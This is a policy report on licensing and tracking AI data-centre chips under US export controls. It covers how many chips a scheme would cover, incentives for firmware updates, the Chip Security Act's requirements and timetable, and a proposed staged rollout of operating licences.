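The millions of AI chips that companies have already bought would need new firmware before they could check a licence. New chips from American designers such as Nvidia could have the check built in. Chips from Huawei and other Chinese designers would have it only if China agreed.

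The table shows how coverage might change once every new chip from American designers needs a licence. It assumes that the world's AI computing power doubles each year, that 10% of it always comes from chips outside US influence, and that nobody updates or retires an old chip. These round numbers are for illustration and are not estimates.

| Years after the start | Sold before the scheme | New and licensed | Outside US influence |
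|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 67.5% | 10% |
| 3 | 11% | 79% | 10% |

If only exported chips needed licences, and half of the new chips stayed in the United States, coverage after three years would be about 39% instead of 79%.

A high percentage of licensed chips can also leave a large number unlicensed. The share of old chips falls in the table only because the total grows, so there are as many unlicensed chips after three years as at the start. Anyone who gathered enough of them for a large run could evade a limit on training, and 100,000 H100s are enough for 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

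China probably has that much computing power already. CSIS cites analysts' estimates that more than a million downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. It also reports an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC. If each of those Huawei chips had a third of an H100's speed, together they would match more than six clusters of 100,000 H100s. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that US controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Licensing American chips would not be enough to stop it either.

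Offline licensing could slow down a smuggler or a company with no access to Chinese chips, but it could not enforce a worldwide cap on training unless China put a similar check in its own chips.

### Persuading owners to update old chips

A manufacturer cannot force owners to install new firmware on chips they already have, but it can pressure them to do so. Nvidia could limit warranty repairs and software fixes to owners who install the licensing firmware, and refuse to sell new chips to those who don't. The US government could make the update a condition of an owner's next export licence, and the owner could prove compliance with a signed attestation report.

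These measures would work best on companies that are still growing. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 H100s that each earn $2 an hour, or about $175 million a year in total. If it saw a 1% chance that a licensing fault would stop them all for a month, its expected loss would be about $150,000, which is small compared with the value of being able to buy the next generation of chips.

Some owners would refuse anyway:

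- A smuggler has no valid warranty, can't buy openly from Nvidia and would lose the use of the chips.
- A foreign government may care less about the expected cost than about giving Washington a way to stop its computers.
- A company that has borrowed money against its chips may need the lender's consent to a change that could make them worthless.
- An owner who plans to sell old chips may get a higher price for ones without a lock.

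Nvidia's experience with monitoring suggests that customers would be slow to adopt offline licensing voluntarily. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes Nvidia's location feature as an optional update that customers install themselves, designed first for Blackwell chips. The resulting tool, Fleet Intelligence, covers only a small share of the millions of chips in use. Customers would have much more reason to refuse firmware that could stop their chips.

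Even a threat to cut off supply doesn't make everyone update their devices. About 22% of Eskom customers' electricity meters still needed recoding after the deadline. If the owners of a million H100s left the same share without an update, 220,000 chips would remain unlicensed. Together, those chips could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 13 days.

A government could instead pay owners to update their chips. At $5,000 a chip, a million updates would cost $5 billion, and the owners it most wanted to reach would be the least likely to accept. The government would probably do better to focus on new chips and let old ones wear out, while inspecting for large collections of them.

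### What manufacturers and buyers would gain

A licence check makes a chip less attractive to buyers. A buyer who saw a 5% chance each year of permanently losing licences would expect about 7% less use from the chip over three years, and so might want to pay about 7% less for it.

That discount would cost the manufacturer money on sales that are already legal, but 93% of the price is much better than nothing when the government would otherwise forbid the sale. It therefore makes sense to start with chips that could not be exported without a licence check.

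rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* sets out a version of this bargain. Under its plan, written for an earlier US system that sorted countries into tiers, buyers in less trusted countries could have extra chips if those chips had a "High Security" certificate. The suggested ceiling was 1,700 chips, though the proposal allows for a higher or lower one. If they were H100s, 1,700 chips would need almost five years for a 10^26 FLOP run, so a failure of the security features would do limited damage.

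Some companies already expect to profit from tighter checks. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that six companies backed the Chip Security Act in a letter to congressional leaders, predicting "increased sales, faster export approvals" and access to new markets. The bill's lead sponsors made a similar case to the Commerce Secretary in a letter published by Senator Cotton's office (2026). But both letters concern ways to detect smuggling, and a buyer might accept a location check but reject a chip that could stop working.

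China is the largest closed market. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from there, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland. If the AI Overwatch Act blocks sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, a manufacturer would gain little from adding a licence check unless lawmakers exempted licensed chips.

Manufacturers would also worry about liability. If faulty licensing firmware stopped a million chips for one day, and each would have earned $2 an hour, their owners would lose $48 million. Nvidia may see little benefit in taking that risk. It told MIT Technology Review in October that the known diversion of controlled products was "a drop in the ocean" compared with the capacity China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

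The industry's main commercial argument is that buyers will turn to foreign chips. Transformer describes the fear that tracking requirements could start an international move away from American technology, and requiring operating licences would give buyers a stronger reason to switch. China, however, is already moving away without these requirements. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds that permission to sell H200s helped Chinese firms train models in the short term but did not appear to change China's push to build its own AI chips. Selling chips without a licence requirement may therefore do little to keep Chinese customers, though it could matter more in countries that have not yet chosen a supplier.

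### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act concerns location and diversion, not permission to compute. The most recent full text publicly available is the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June. It would require exported AI data-centre chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The Commerce Secretary could accept any of these:

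- regular audits or stock counts at the approved site
- regular statements from a trusted company, normally one based in the United States, that it controls the chips and can account for all of them
- location checks that time a signal between the chip and a trusted server
- another method that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

A company could therefore comply without changing its chips. The bill covers only new exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so a chip that is already abroad and stays with its owner would not need a mechanism. Chips in the United States are exempt.

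The June text of the bill states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing stops a device from working outside a set area). However, it does not expressly forbid the Secretary from requiring them.

It is less clear whether the bill would let the Secretary require operating licences. The first set of rules is about detecting diversion, and a licence check does not by itself show where a chip is. A later part of the bill gives a stronger basis, because it requires the Secretary to study ways of preventing "unauthorized use", as an operating licence does, and then allows the Secretary to require "enhanced" mechanisms. But a manufacturer could argue that Congress would have mentioned something as drastic as a lock if it had meant to allow one. An authority would be unwise to base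 a licensing scheme on such an uncertain power.

The table shows the timetable if the bill became law on 31 December 2026.

| Latest date | What the June text requires or allows |
|---|---|
| Late July 2027 | Commerce reports on possible mechanisms, their costs and the export rules it could relax for chips that have them |
| Late September 2027 | Commerce publishes draft rules |
| End of 2027 | Commerce issues final rules, and exported chips must have a mechanism |
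| End of 2028 | Commerce reports on possible improvements, then repeats the study each year for three years |
| End of 2030 | Commerce's power to require improvements from the first of these studies runs out |

The studies could be more useful to a licensing scheme than the first set of rules. From 2028, Commerce would have to examine how well different methods prevent tampering and unauthorised use, whether they slow the chip, and whether they create new weaknesses. It would also have to estimate the cost of defeating each method "at-scale", a figure the published licensing designs lack.

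The bill would also allow, but not require, the Secretary to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. A licensing authority would need such a record. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues for making it compulsory. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived.

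Lawmakers have weakened the bill over time. Rehman notes that the May 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days to require the first mechanisms, which lawmakers later extended to a year. The version that a House committee passed in March required the final rules to make companies report suspected diversion or tampering, but the June version only allows the rules to do so. The June version also limits the first requirement to what Commerce recommends in its report.

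Commerce could waive any part of the Act if it found that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness, among other conditions. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

The final text could differ from the June version, although Eastland's sources described the changes to the chip bills as minimal. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, predicted that the Senate's defence bill would include the Act. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, gave it on 3 December, a day before Bloomberg published Eastland's report. Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century, so the Act now looks likely to become law. However, chip companies can still lobby at this stage. In 2025, Nvidia led a successful effort, with White House support, to remove a different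 chip bill from the package.

### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a trade body that includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It called the proposed on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that a rushed mandate could damage trust in American chips (SIA, 2026). In an earlier letter, SIA and other industry groups had asked for a full technical review before Congress legislated.

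Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia took a different view in private. He says its representatives reacted to the proposed measures with "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

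Foster has designed computer chips, but he supports the bill, so his recollection alone would not be enough. Other evidence supports his account. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes of location checks on H100s. Two weeks after Foster's interview, Nvidia made its own location software compulsory for some foreign customers. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, found signal-based checks to be the cheapest of the bill's options.

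SIA's objection therefore gives little reason to think that location checks cannot work, but more reason to worry about how reliable they would be across millions of chips. The CAIS Action Fund complains that the industry wants proof that the checks work at global scale before allowing the deployment that could provide it. A phased rollout would be a reasonable response to both concerns.

Operating licences can fairly be called untested. None of this evidence shows that they are feasible, because a licence check also has to stop the chip and resist tampering.

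### Foster's proposal for operating licences

Before the Chip Security Act was introduced in May 2025, Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track exported chips and to prevent them from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls. The Act included only the tracking.

He now plans to propose the lock separately. In November 2026 he said he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027 requiring licences to operate advanced chips, with each chip's licence verified before the chip could connect. This is the closest current US proposal to the scheme in the 2024 designs. It would be an offline scheme only if the law let licences arrive as files instead of requiring each chip to contact a server.

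A bill for offline licensing would have to settle several matters that the Chip Security Act avoids. It would need to name the licensing authority, give chip owners a fast way to appeal, and decide who pays for wrongful stoppages. It would also have to decide whether chips inside the United States need licences. Exempting them would be popular with American companies, but it would give foreign buyers good reason to see the scheme as a way to control them rather than as a safety measure.

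### A staged sequence

A government could introduce licensing in stages to learn whether the lock works before many people depend on it. The numbers below are suggestions.

| Stage | Chips involved | Test to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial | A few hundred chips with trial firmware | Outside experts cannot unlock the hundredth chip for less than $100,000 |
| Register and location checks | New exports | The checks find at least 45 of 50 chips that officials have secretly moved, within a month |
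| Rehearsal without a lock | 10,000 chips at a volunteer's data centre | No licence fails in six months |
| Licensed exports | Up to 2,000 chips for each buyer, which could not otherwise be exported | Chips stop on time after a trial refusal, and inspectors find none unlocked |
| General licensing | All new data-centre chips, at home and abroad | The appeals panel rules on every trial refusal before the chips stop |

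The laboratory trial can go ahead without a new law if a manufacturer is willing to share its designs. The register and location checks can start at the same time under the Chip Security Act, because they don't depend on a lock. That stage should also limit false alarms. If a server checked 100,000 chips a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, inspectors would have to investigate ten false alarms daily.

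In the rehearsal, chips would check real licences and record when they would have stopped, but keep running. With licences that last 6.4 days, 10,000 chips would need about 286,000 renewals in six months. If none failed, the authority could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below about one in 95,000. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips, which needs 5.7 million renewals a year, could have up to 60 wrongful halts a year. The authority should run a longer rehearsal if operators could not tolerate that many.

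The limit on licensed exports reduces the harm if the lock fails in its first real use. At the speeds assumed in this report, 2,000 unlocked H100s would need four years to perform 10^26 operations. Ten buyers who secretly combined their chips could reach that total in about five months, so the authority would also have to limit total sales to connected buyers. If a buyer had unlocked 20 of its 2,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine about 280 to have a 95% chance of picking at least one unlocked chip.

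The trial refusal should cut off the supply of new licences just as a real refusal would. The authority would stop signing licences for part of the cluster on an agreed date, compensate the owner and measure how long those chips kept running. If they ran longer than their loaded and saved licences allowed, either the owner had a hidden stockpile or the meter was wrong.

General licensing should wait until a hardware version of the lock passes the same attack test as the trial firmware, because general licensing would give states a reason to spend heavily on defeating the lock. A sensible time to decide whether to continue would be when Commerce completes its first study of tampering costs, due by the end of 2028 if the Act passes this year. If outside experts could still unlock chips cheaply by then, the government should keep the register, location checks and inspections, but leave out the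 lock.
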